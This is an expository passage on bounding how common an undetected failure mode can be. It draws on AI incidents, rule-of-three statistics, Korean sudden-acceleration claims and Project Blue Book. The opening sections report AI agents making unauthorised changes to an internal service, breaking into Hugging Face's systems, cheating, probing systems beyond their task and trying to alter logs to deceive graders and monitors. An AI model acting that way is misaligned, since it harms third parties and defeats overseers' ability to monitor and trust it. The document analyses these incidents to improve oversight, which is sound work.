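Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that its targets were real. It also had not examined the fourth case as closely as the other three. METR has agreed to investigate all four, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

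OpenAI had a different problem. Its staff had seen several signs before the attack but had not understood how serious they were. In its August technical report, OpenAI traces the agents' message board to May, when the agents began leaving notes on an internal service. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent leaving notes there, and also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. An outage in early July led them to discover unauthorised changes to the service, which they repaired, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant.

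The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI linked them to the intrusion on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it, and confirmed the link by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the report as an account of warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The first four steps of the chain had worked more than once, so an auditor who checked only that OpenAI's monitors raised alerts and that its staff followed them up would have judged the process favourably.

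Afterwards, OpenAI searched the written reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both become more common during the training that produced the model chiefly responsible. OpenAI says hindsight has improved its recall, the share of relevant cases its search finds. To judge that claim, an outsider needs to know how many cases the search still misses.

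Models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to deceive automated graders. OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use and reports that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But a successful attempt would have been harder to observe. Finding only failed attempts is good evidence that none succeeded if OpenAI compared the logs with a copy the models could not reach, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

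Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, worked with OpenAI to assess the models' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that both published on the same day as OpenAI. OpenAI describes their task as assessing behaviour during the known incident. Such an assessment can help explain a known case, but it doesn't measure how many others a search has missed.

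### Measuring what a search misses

The evaluator can measure a search's sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) by planting cases and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 17 of 20, the estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%.

If the search finds every planted case, she can still calculate how poor it might be. A search with sensitivity $s$ finds all of $n$ planted cases with probability $s^n$. Setting that probability at 5% gives the lowest sensitivity that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence:

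$$s_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 30 planted cases, this is 90%. She would need 59, all found, to claim at least 95%.

Anthropic's four known incidents worked like planted cases in its wide search, which found all four. That result supports only the claim that the search's sensitivity is at least about 47%. Even that figure may be too high, because the searchers already knew about the four incidents when they began. All four also came from evaluations that the same partner built, so an incident of a different kind might be harder to find.

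The steps the evaluator tests depend on where she plants a case. A false entry in the log archive tests only the reviewer. If she stages a visible failure on a customer's system without warning the staff, she also tests whether anyone notices it, reports it and keeps the record. With the invented figures in the table, the first test would give 75% and the second 38%. Neither would show how often the real failure has a visible effect. The planted cases have to resemble the suspected failure, including any damage it does to the logs. She also needs a list of them so that nobody later counts them as real incidents.

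Her other option is to have two reviewers search the same logs independently and compare what they find. Suppose they look for runs in which the agent opened a file outside its folder for any reason. Reviewer A finds 24, reviewer B finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. B found 16 of A's 24, which suggests that B catches about 67% of cases. A found 16 of B's 20, or 80%. If A's 24 cases are 80% of the total, the total is 30. In general, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ cases on the two lists and $m$ on both, the estimated total is

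$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{24 \times 20}{16} = 30.$$

Together the reviewers found 28 different cases and probably missed about two, so their combined sensitivity is about 93%. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A 95% interval for the total number of cases runs from 28 to about 33.

The method assumes that a case one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If there were ten more runs in which the log left out the file's location, neither reviewer could have recognised them. The true total would be 40 and the combined sensitivity 70%, but the two lists would be the same and the formula would still give 30. Two copies of one language model are a poor choice of reviewers because they are likely to miss the same cases. A person and a program that searches for file paths would be less likely to do so, although neither can find what the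 log doesn't contain.

This calculation is unreliable for Anthropic's two searches because they were not independent. The people running the second search already knew about the four incidents it found, and the first had covered only a small part of the files. The first search found three of those four incidents, so the formula gives a total of four, with none left to find. METR could provide a better comparison if it searched a sample of transcripts for milder incidents before seeing Anthropic's list of them.

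The calculation also fails if neither reviewer finds a stray-password login, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero whether there were none to find or the reviewers missed many. The evaluator's reviewers therefore looked for any file opened outside the agent's folder, which does happen. Polio programmes similarly judge their surveillance by how much paralysis from other causes it detects. The 93% applies to stray-password logins only if they would be about as easy to spot in the logs, and if the evaluator doubts that, she has to plant some.

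## Calculating how common the failure could still be

An evaluator who knows roughly how often her search misses the failure can calculate the highest failure rate consistent with her record. The calculation is easiest when she has searched every run and found no sign of the failure.

### The bound after a clean record

Suppose a failure mode causes a failure in a share $p$ of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it appears in none of $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

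$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so $3/n$ is a good approximation, known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the exact bound is 0.299% and the approximation is 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30, at a time when surgeons were claiming that their series of keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. (Other formulas give slightly different answers. The ROGUE-AI researchers' bound of 20% after 15 clean sessions would be 18% here.)

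An evaluator can also start from the rate she wants to rule out and calculate how many clean runs she needs. With confidence $c$, the number is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to plan tests of software that estimates the ages of shop customers. At 95% confidence, ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, ruling out 0.5% takes 598, and ruling out 0.2% takes 1,497. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials.

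When a record contains no failures, the best single estimate of the failure rate is zero, which is easy to mistake for a finding that the failure mode is absent. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with a true rate of 0.5%, which has a 0.67% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials. If the true rate is 0.1%, that chance is 37%.

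The formula applies only if the runs are independent, and real runs often aren't. If an agent repeats 100 tasks ten times each and always gets the same result on the same task, 1,000 clean runs count as only 100 independent runs, and the bound is 3%. The runs should also resemble ordinary use. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out that age-estimation software is more likely to fail on some customers than on others. If a test included too many 12-year-olds, the bound would be valid for that test but a poor guide to the failure rate in a shop where most under-age customers are 17.

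### Allowing for failures that the search misses

If a search recognises only a share $d$ of the failures, a run has a probability of $pd$ of producing a recognised failure. A clean record therefore limits $pd$, and dividing by $d$ gives the limit on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d} \approx \frac{3}{nd}.$$

Detection of 50% doubles the bound, and detection of 10% multiplies it by ten. If detection is zero, there is no bound at all.

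The evaluator can only estimate $d$, by planting cases or comparing reviewers. If her search found 17 of 20 planted cases, dividing by 85% raises a bound of 0.30% to 0.35%. But the same result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 62%, which would raise the bound to 0.48%. The higher figure is safer when a mistake would be serious.

She could also use Bayes' rule to combine the clean record with what she believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using real prior information, because the standard ways of representing ignorance can give conflicting results. After 1,000 clean runs, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 0.10%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 0.05%.

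Adding upper bounds together can overstate the total risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds. Suppose the evaluator lists 20 failure modes in advance and sees none of them in 1,000 runs. The 0.3% bound then applies to the share of runs with any of the 20 modes. Adding a separate 0.3% bound for each mode would give a needlessly high bound of 6%.

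The $3/n$ shortcut doesn't work if the evaluator chooses the modes after seeing which ones failed to appear. If she begins with 75 possible modes and reports bounds only for those that didn't occur, a simple correction divides the 5% error allowance by 75, which raises the bound to about $7.3/n$. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes a method that avoids correcting for the whole list. There may also be modes that nobody has listed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) puts an upper limit on the probability of the most common type not yet seen, using the example of undiscovered species. The evaluator could apply this to failure modes if she could reliably tell one mode from another, but she can't do that for cases she hasn't explained.

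### The Korean sudden-acceleration claims

South Korea's National Forensic Service examines crashes in which the driver says the car accelerated by itself. Moon (2024), in *No evidence of 'unintended acceleration' in cars*, reported the service's results for 364 claims made since 2020. In all 321 cases it could analyse, the driver had pressed the accelerator. The other 43 vehicles were too damaged to analyse fully.

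With no genuine case among 321, the upper bound is 0.93% of analysable claims. If the analysis would have recognised only half of the genuine cases, the bound is 1.86%. (The 50% is an illustration, not an estimate.)

The number of genuine faults among the 43 unexplained claims depends on how similar those claims are to the other 321. If genuine faults are no more common among the 43, the 0.93% bound allows at most 0.4 of a case, so there are probably none. If they are ten times as common, the 43 could include about four. Without an assumption about how common they are, all 43 could be genuine, which would be 11.8% of all the claims.

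Other press reports give different totals, mostly because they cover different periods. Asia Economy's *Braking Always Stops the Vehicle* gives figures to June 2024, and The Korea Times' *Forensic agency conducts record no. of 'unintended speeding' car crash analysis* (2024) gives them to October. Asia Economy's *Most Cases Found to Be Pedal Misapplication... Sudden Acceleration Evaluation Requests Halved* (2025) gives yearly counts from 2021 to August 2025, which show that Moon's total of 364 matches the period from January 2020 to August 2024.

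| Period | Claims | Pedal error | Unresolved | Upper bound among resolved claims | Share if every unresolved claim is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to June 2024 | 334 | 277 | 57 | 1.08% | 17.1% |
| 2020 to August 2024 | 364 | 321 | 43 | 0.93% | 11.8% |
| 2020 to October 2024 | 382 | 327 | 55 | 0.91% | 14.4% |
| 2021 to August 2025 | 396 | 340 | 56 | 0.88% | 14.1% |

The unresolved counts are harder to reconcile. They fall from 57 to 43 in two months, then rise to 55 in the next two, although only 18 new claims arrived. The definitions may differ. Moon's 43 are vehicles with too much damage, while the other reports also count vehicles without usable data from an event data recorder. The forensic service may have analysed some of the vehicles without usable data using other evidence, but none of the reports explains the difference. The bound among resolved claims stays close to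 1% whichever count is used, but the worst case ranges from 12% to 17%.

A separate count covers 149 suspected cases that the press reported in 2025. According to Segye Ilbo's *지난해 급발진 주장사고 70%는 페달 오조작…4건 중 3건은 60대 이상* (2026), the Korea Automobile Testing & Research Institute found that 109 were pedal errors, two were still under investigation and 38 had no known cause. Financial News' *Investigations into Alleged Sudden Acceleration* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed a vehicle defect in any of them. The upper bound on the defect rate, calculated from the 109 explained cases, is 2.7%. In the worst case, all 40 unexplained or pending cases were defects, which would be 27% of the 149. Adding these cases to the forensic service's would be a mistake because some crashes probably appear in both counts.

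These percentages are shares of claims, so they don't measure how often cars accelerate by themselves per mile or per year, and they can change when drivers' behaviour changes. The forensic service received 96 claims in the first eight months of 2024 and 40 in the same months of 2025, a drop that Asia Economy attributes to greater public awareness of pedal errors. If there were one genuine fault in each period, its share of claims would have risen from 1% to 2.5% without any change in the cars.

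Claims are also a small and unusual selection of crashes. *Acceleration Control Pedal Error (ACPE) Cases in South Korea* (Lim, 2025) gives insurance figures of about 2,000 pedal-error accidents a year. In 2023 there were 2,078, but the forensic service received only 105 claims, so most drivers who press the wrong pedal apparently don't appear in its figures.

A forensic official said, according to The Korea Times, that genuine sudden acceleration may be less likely than "being hit by lightning". That comparison is plausible, but only when the number of vehicles is considered as well as the share of claims. South Korea has about 26 million registered vehicles. If all 55 unresolved claims to October 2024 were genuine, there would be about one case a year for every 2.3 million vehicles. A failure mode could therefore account for 14% of claims and still be very rare on the road. The true rate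 would be higher if some genuine cases never reached the forensic service or if the service wrongly classified some as pedal error.

### Forty failures with six unexplained

With 20,000 runs, the percentages are inconveniently small, so suppose the evaluator's 40 failures came from 1,000 runs instead. She has still traced 34 of them to other causes and left six unexplained. Assume for now that those attributions are right and that the record includes every failure.

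If none of the six came from the suspected mode, the clean-record formula applies and the upper bound is 0.30%. If $k$ of them did, the bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

| Unexplained failures caused by the mode | Upper bound, 1,000 runs | Upper bound, 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.015% |
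| 1 | 0.47% | 0.024% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 0.039% |
| 6 | 1.18% | 0.059% |

Whether the six unexplained incidents matter depends on the failure rate her client will tolerate. In the original case, the client would accept one failure in 1,000 runs, or 0.1%. With 20,000 runs, even the worst case of 0.059% is low enough, so she can call the mode rare without explaining any of the six. With only 1,000 runs, the bound would be 0.30% even if she explained all six, which is too high. She would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring it down to 0.1%.

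The unexplained failures affect the decision when the tolerated rate falls between the bounds. If the client would accept 1% and she has 1,000 runs, she must show that at least two of the six failures did not come from the failure mode, though she doesn't need to find out what caused them. Excluding two would lower the bound to 0.91%.

If she counts all six unexplained failures as occurrences of the mode, the bound for 20,000 runs is 0.059%. But if only 30% of occurrences leave a record that survives until her review, the bound rises to about 0.20%, twice what the client will accept.

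### Estimating the missing causes

An evaluator often has some idea of the likely causes of the unexplained cases, and statisticians have several ways to use that information. The simplest is proportional allocation, which divides the unexplained cases among the known causes in the same proportions as the explained ones. If the evaluator traced 17 failures to vague instructions, 12 to the tool bug and five to a wrong path, and could not explain six, this method would assign three of the six to vague instructions, about two to the tool bug and about one to a wrong path.

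The method would assign none of the six unexplained failures to a stray password, because she has never attributed a failure to one. It will always give zero for a failure mode that investigators have yet to identify, however common that mode is. She can avoid this mistake by using the upper bound instead of the estimate. Since none of the 34 explained failures was attributed to a stray password, the mode could account for up to 8.4% of failures, or about half a case among the six.

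Proportional allocation is valid when causes are "missing at random". Despite the name, this doesn't require the gaps to be haphazard. It requires that cases with the same recorded features have the same mix of causes whether or not someone identified the cause:

$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{unexplained}, W) = P(\text{cause} \mid \text{explained}, W),$$

where $W$ is everything recorded about the case. If one customer keeps poor logs and also uses an unusual folder layout, the evaluator can allocate that customer's unexplained failures using only its own explained failures. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (2018) recommends using extra information in this way to make the assumption more plausible. It only helps if there are explained cases with the same features. In Korea, there may be no analysable car with the same damage as one of the wrecks.

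Dividing by the detection probability relies on a similar assumption. If the explanations for the other six are missing at random, any failure from the mode had an 85% chance of being among the 34 she could explain. Dividing 0.30% by 0.85 gives a bound of 0.35%, compared with 1.18% in the worst case.

#### Partly identified causes

Sometimes an investigator can narrow a failure to a few possible causes but can't tell which one was responsible. Reliability engineers call the cause of such a failure "masked". For example, *Reliability Estimation in Coherent Systems* (2018) describes data that Flehinger and colleagues published in 2002, covering four years of hard-drive failures with three possible causes. For some drives, the investigators knew only that the cause was one of two, or any of the three.

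Miyakawa had worked out the simplest case in 1984. A machine has parts A and B and stops if either fails. Each part has a constant failure rate, written $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$. Over an operating time $T$, investigators trace $n_A$ failures to A and $n_B$ to B, and cannot decide about another $m$. The likelihood, which measures how well a pair of rates fits these data, is

$$L = \lambda_A^{n_A}\,\lambda_B^{n_B}\,(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)^m\,e^{-(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)T}.$$

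The undecided failures contribute the sum of the two rates because either part could have caused them. The rate for A that fits best is

$$\hat\lambda_A = \frac{n_A+n_B+m}{T}\times\frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B},$$

which is the overall failure rate multiplied by A's share of the explained failures. With two causes, the likelihood method therefore gives the same answer as proportional allocation.

With three causes, partial information can change the answer. Usher and Hodgson (1988) extended the method to three parts in *Maximum likelihood analysis of component reliability using masked system life-test data* and solved it by repeated approximation. Lin, Usher and Guess later found an exact solution in *Exact Maximum Likelihood Estimation Using Masked System Data*.

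Suppose the evaluator can tell that four of her six unexplained failures came from either the tool bug or a wrong path, while the other two could have come from any of the three ordinary causes. The likelihood method assigns 17.9 of the 40 failures to instructions, 15.6 to the bug and 6.5 to a wrong path. Proportional allocation would have assigned 20 to instructions, even though she had ruled out that cause for four of the six.

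In this example, both methods assign zero to stray passwords because she left them off the list. Adding them might not help, since a likelihood method usually attributes an ambiguous failure to a cause she has already seen often.

These models also usually assume that the true cause doesn't affect whether investigators can identify it. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) gives Basu and Tiwari's exact version, in which the probability that a cause is masked is the same for every cause and every failure time. This assumption would be wrong if the tool bug normally leaves an error message and a wrong path leaves nothing. Most failures that could have either cause would then come from wrong paths, and the model would attribute too many of them to the bug. In *Dependent masking and system life data analysis*, Guttman, Lin and colleagues developed a method for two-part systems in which the true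 cause can affect the masking. But the unexplained cases alone aren't enough to estimate the size of that effect.

#### Why causes are seldom missing at random

The cause of a failure often affects whether anyone can identify that cause. In HIV programmes in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, for example, staff may record a patient who died at home as having stopped treatment. The programmes try to trace missing patients, but the ones they can't find may be more likely to have died. *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the missing-at-random assumption is implausible in this setting and notes that the observed data generally can't test it.

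The Korean claims have the same problem. A car that accelerated because of a fault might crash harder than one whose driver quickly released the wrong pedal. Such faults would then be more common among the wrecks too damaged to analyse. But severe damage doesn't always prevent an analysis. Investigators recovered data from the July 2024 crash near Seoul City Hall, which killed nine people. In the 2025 press-reported cases, some causes were missing because the crashes were minor and insurers settled them without a police investigation.

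An AI agent's failure mode may disrupt the logs or look like normal operation. Investigators may also work harder on failures that look dangerous, which would leave mostly harmless ones unexplained. The failure mode may therefore be more or less common among the unexplained cases than among the explained ones. The evaluator can compare the recorded features of the two groups, but similar features don't guarantee similar causes.

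#### Worst-case bounds and what lies between

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate bounds without any assumption about the missing cases. If a share $u$ of cases is unexplained and investigators attributed a share $a$ of all cases to the failure mode, the true share is between

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad a+u.$$

If the 321 findings are right, the failure could have caused between 0% and 11.8% of the 364 Korean claims. This range holds no matter why the other causes are missing. More data would reduce sampling error, but the range would be just as wide with 36,400 claims if investigators still couldn't explain 11.8% of them. Only better investigation or a justified assumption can narrow it.

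Bakoyannis and colleagues use an odds ratio to explore the possibilities between missing at random and the worst case. It compares the odds of a cause in unexplained cases with the odds in explained cases that have the same recorded features. An odds ratio of 1 means the causes are missing at random. If we start from the Korean forensic service's 0.93% bound, an odds ratio of 10 allows 3.7 genuine faults among the 43. That is close to the earlier figure of four, which came from multiplying the probability itself by ten.

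They also recommend working backwards to find how different the missing cases would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the conclusion is that at most 5% of the 364 Korean crashes were genuine faults. At the 0.93% upper bound, the 321 analysable cases would include about three genuine faults, so the total would exceed 5% only if the other 43 included more than 15, a rate about 38 times as high. An expert who thinks a factor of ten is possible but 38 is absurd can accept the 5% claim without accepting that the causes are missing at random.

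A better solution is to investigate some of the unexplained cases again. *Estimating component-defect probability from masked system success/failure data* describes a two-stage procedure in which investigators intensively analyse a sample of masked cases. If the Korean forensic service chose ten of the 43 at random and found enough evidence to rule out a vehicle fault in all ten, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at most nine of the 43 were genuine. The worst case would then fall from 11.8% of claims to 2.5%.

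The new evidence can come from sources other than the damaged recorder, such as security video. After a van killed three people at a ferry port on the island of Udo in November 2025, the driver claimed sudden acceleration. Segye Ilbo reports that security video showed no brake lights, which should have come on if he had pressed the brake. But the service has to choose which crashes to re-examine at random. If it re-examined only the ten with the best video, the other 33 could still be different.

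### When explained cases have the wrong cause

All of these calculations depend on the explained cases having been explained correctly. If investigators sometimes mistake the suspected failure for something else, they will have counted some of its cases as explained.

An investigator can have high overall accuracy and still miss every genuine fault. Suppose 1,000 claims include ten genuine vehicle faults, and he blames pedal error every time. He will be right in 99% of cases, but his chance of recognising a genuine fault is zero. The upper bound on how common such faults could be depends on that chance, not on his overall accuracy. The UK Post Office similarly failed to recognise genuine faults when it blamed subpostmasters for errors made by its Horizon software.

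The Korean findings have better support because they rest on recorder data. As with the Toyota recorders, though, a sensor fault could produce the same record as a pressed pedal, so evidence about the brake also matters. Asia Economy describes a test in which the forensic service disabled the brake controller of a Genesis GV80 on a lift. Pressing the brake pedal about 1.3 cm still stopped the wheels and turned on the brake lights. This makes it harder to argue that a driver was braking when the lights stayed off, although the test involved one car and one kind of fault.

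Wrong attributions can matter more to the evaluator than the six unexplained failures. Suppose a language model diagnosed her 34 resolved failures and was right about half the time, roughly as often as the best models identified the failing step in short runs. Then 17 diagnoses would be wrong. In the worst case, the suspected mode caused all 17 of those failures as well as the six unexplained ones. That would make 23 possible occurrences in 1,000 runs and raise the upper bound from 1.18% to 3.2%.

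That worst case is unlikely, since many wrong diagnoses would merely confuse one ordinary cause with another. The investigator can lower the bound by checking each resolved failure directly for the suspected mode. If a complete login record shows no stray password, the mode did not cause that failure, even if "vague instruction" is the wrong explanation. Suppose 25 of the 34 resolved failures pass this check. Then only the other nine and the six unresolved ones remain in doubt, and the bound falls to 2.3%. An investigator who wants to show that a mode is absent should therefore record which failures the evidence shows it did not cause, as well as the cause she thinks most likely for each.

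### Very low failure rates

Some failures are so harmful that even a rate of one in a million would be unacceptable. Aviation regulators conventionally expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

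Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained the problem in their 1993 paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed how little a failure-free test says about the distant future. Suppose a system has a constant failure rate and someone begins by treating all rates as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $s$ hours without one is

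$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the probability of a million more is about 0.1%. A much stronger conclusion requires strong evidence from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources of evidence, including mathematical proof, good development methods and experience with similar products, but did not think these could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours either.

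An AI agent can accumulate runs much faster than an aircraft accumulates flight hours. A billion independent runs with no failure would give an upper bound of three in a billion on the failure rate, but only if a log search could detect the failure and the agent stayed the same throughout. If the provider changes the model every few weeks, the evaluator has to restart the count or justify including runs from earlier versions.

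Later researchers, including Littlewood and Strigini, developed conservative Bayesian inference to make cautious use of other evidence. An assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, such as an 80% probability that a system's design rules out a failure. She then makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo applied this approach in 2013 to systems that might be entirely free of faults. Suppose the evaluator can justify her 80% probability that the stray-password mode doesn't exist, and can show that it caused no failures in 20,000 runs. If the mode does exist, let its rate be $q$. The probability that the next 20,000 runs will also be free of it is

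$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2(1-q)^{40{,}000}}{0.8 + 0.2(1-q)^{20{,}000}}.$$

She doesn't know $q$, so she uses one in 27,000, which is roughly the value that makes this probability lowest. At that rate, the probability is 94%, and she can be much more confident than the 50% that Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give her.

The same calculation can't make her more confident that the mode doesn't exist, because its rate could be so low that 20,000 clean runs would be almost certain with or without it. In the least favourable case, the probability that the mode is absent stays at 80%, however many clean runs she adds. To raise that probability, she needs better evidence about the design or a good reason to think that the mode, if it existed, would occur often enough to show up in her runs.

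## Comparing unexplained cases with explained ones

The evaluator's six unexplained failures can also be evidence as a group. If they are ordinary failures that happened to have sparse logs, they should resemble the 34 explained ones in everything except the logs. If a hidden failure mode caused several of them, those may have something else in common, such as a software version, a type of task, a customer's setup or a date.

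Suppose five of the six unexplained failures came from the agent's newest version, which produced only ten of the 34 explained ones. If the six were a random draw from all 40 failures, five or more would come from the new version about 2% of the time. That looks like a cluster, but it is weaker evidence if she also checked other features. If she tested version, task, setup and date separately, and the tests were independent, she would have a 19% chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold by luck alone. She would do better to decide in advance which feature the suspected mode would affect, or to check the pattern on later failures.

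She must also consider the quality of the evidence. Suppose nine of the 40 failures have sparse logs, including all six unexplained ones, and seven of the nine came from the new version. If the six were drawn at random from those nine, five or more would come from the new version 58% of the time. The worse logs for the new version's failures would then be enough to explain the cluster, without a hidden failure mode.

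This adjustment can hide a real problem if the failure mode itself damages the logs. The evaluator can check for this by looking at logs from successful runs. If the new version's logs are sparse there too, someone probably changed the logging. If they are sparse only after failures, she has reason to suspect the failure mode.

Finding no cluster is weak evidence that a failure mode is absent when there are only six cases. Suppose the mode caused three of the six and occurs only in the new version, while each ordinary failure has a 30% chance of coming from that version. At least two of the other three cases would also have to come from the new version to bring its total to five, which would happen only about 22% of the time. A failure mode that affects every version equally would produce no such cluster.

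### Project Blue Book's "knowns" and "unknowns"

*Project Blue Book Special Report No. 14* (Air Technical Intelligence Center, 1955), a US Air Force study of unidentified objects reported in the sky, contains the largest early comparison of this kind. The Air Force wanted to know whether any of the objects could be technology unknown to the United States. The analysts rejected about 800 reports as too vague or contradictory. They combined the remaining 3,201 reports into 2,199 sightings, so that an event with many witnesses would count once. They classified 434 sightings as "unknown", meaning the description matched no known object or phenomenon, and the other 1,765 as "known".

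The analysts then compared the two groups on six characteristics: colour, number of objects, shape, duration, speed and brightness. They used the chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of counts differ. For each category within a characteristic, they scaled the known count down to match a total of 434, subtracted it from the unknown count, squared the difference and divided by the scaled count. For example, 41 known sightings involved 11 or more objects, which scales to about ten. There were 25 such unknowns, so the category contributed $(25-10)^2/10 = 22.5$. The contributions from all the categories for number of objects added up to 40.7. Chance alone would produce a total above 13.3 only 1% of the time.

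All six characteristics except brightness differed by more than their 1% thresholds. But astronomical objects such as meteors were easy to identify, which made the known group look different. For instance, they accounted for 98 of the 130 known green sightings. When the analysts removed all 479 astronomical cases, colour no longer differed significantly. Number and speed still passed the 1% threshold, but shape, duration and brightness passed only the 5% threshold.

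The Air Technical Intelligence Center called these results inconclusive. It thought the unknowns were most likely familiar objects in different proportions, with more aircraft and fewer meteors, for example. A panel then re-examined 164 unknowns with extra information, such as the position of the sun, and found possible ordinary explanations for 57. Only 12 of all the unknowns had descriptions detailed enough to help define a new type of object, and those 12 descriptions did not match. The report concluded that it was "highly improbable" that any of the sightings involved technology beyond the scientific knowledge of the time.

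#### Objections to the comparison

The calculation overstated the differences because it treated the scaled known counts as exact, although they were also subject to chance. A standard chi-square test allows for chance in both groups. Applied to the same counts without the astronomical cases, it shows significant differences only in number and speed.

Speed was also a poor characteristic to compare. All but about 40 of the unknowns were classified that way only because witnesses had reported manoeuvres no known object could perform, so a witness who overestimated an aircraft's speed could turn a known into an unknown. An evaluator would make the same mistake if she left failures unexplained because they involved many steps, and then treated the number of steps as a sign of a hidden failure mode.

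The "knowns" were not all explained either. They included identifications that the analysts thought more likely right than wrong but not certain, and 240 sightings with too little information to identify. Those 240 sightings also affect the report's most quoted result, that the best reports were the most likely to remain unknown.

| Quality of report | Sightings | Unknown | Insufficient information | Either |
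|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 213 | 33% | 4% | 38% |
| Good | 757 | 25% | 4% | 28% |
| Doubtful | 794 | 13% | 14% | 27% |
| Poor | 435 | 17% | 21% | 38% |

*An Analysis of the Condon Report on the Colorado UFO Project* describes as notable the finding that excellent sighting reports were classed as "unknown" more often than poor ones. This seems to contradict the idea that unknowns are ordinary cases with poor evidence. But a sighting was classed as "unknown" only if its description conflicted with every familiar explanation. Vague descriptions rarely did, so those reports went into "insufficient information" instead. When the two categories are combined, the share of unexplained cases is the same for excellent and poor reports. An AI evaluator should likewise report failures with sparse logs separately from failures that remain puzzling with full logs, and count neither as explained.

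*UFO studies research papers & books*, a page by the UFO group NOUFORS, makes a different mistake. It gives a probability of less than 1% that the unknowns were "just missed KNOWNS". That figure is how often chance would produce such a large difference between the knowns and the unknowns if both groups had the same mix of objects. The unknowns could all be ordinary objects in a different mix, and the test would still give a tiny probability.

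The report's conclusion is open to criticism too. The report acknowledged that inaccurate and incomplete sighting reports might have hidden a pattern, so failing to find one was limited evidence that none existed. Better evidence was that the share of unknowns fell as investigations improved, from about 20% of sightings up to 1952 to 9% of reports in 1953 and 1954, and then to 3% of the 131 reports in early 1955, after a trained squadron began investigating on the spot. We should expect such a decline if the unknowns were ordinary cases with poor evidence, but the same decline would have occurred if investigators had become readier to accept ordinary explanations.

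In *Statistical Analysis*, a chapter of the later Condon report on UFOs, Julian doubted that searching such reports for patterns would ever be much use to the physical sciences. Almost any collection of reports will contain some pattern, so researchers have to test a pattern on reports other than the ones that suggested it. People may also report an object because it seemed unusually fast, which biases the collection. Even a real pattern may have many possible explanations. An AI evaluator has an advantage over the Air Force because she can often rerun the agent in the conditions where the failures cluster.

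### How many unexplained cases to expect

The number of unexplained cases is also evidence, if the evaluator knows how many to expect without the failure mode. Suppose missing evidence alone would leave an average of ten cases unexplained in a record of a certain size, and the failure mode would add an average of five. If cases arise independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how much such counts vary by chance. For an expected background of $b$ cases and $a$ additional ones, seeing $k$ cases changes the odds that the mode is present by a factor of

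$$\frac{P(k \mid \text{present})}{P(k \mid \text{absent})} = \left(\frac{b+a}{b}\right)^{k} e^{-a}.$$

Ten cases give a factor of 0.39, which favours the absence of the failure mode by about 2.6 to 1, while 15 cases give a factor of 2.95, which favours its presence by about 3 to 1. Twelve or 13 cases would be almost no evidence either way. Even 15 would not be decisive, because a background of ten would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time.

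The result depends heavily on how many unexplained cases to expect without the failure mode. If missing evidence alone would leave 15 cases unexplained, the same 15 would favour absence by about 2 to 1. For the evaluator's six unexplained failures, suppose the mode would add three to the number she should expect. Her six then favour its presence by a factor of 3.2 if she should expect three without it, but if she should expect six, the factor falls to 0.57, which is mild evidence that the mode is absent.

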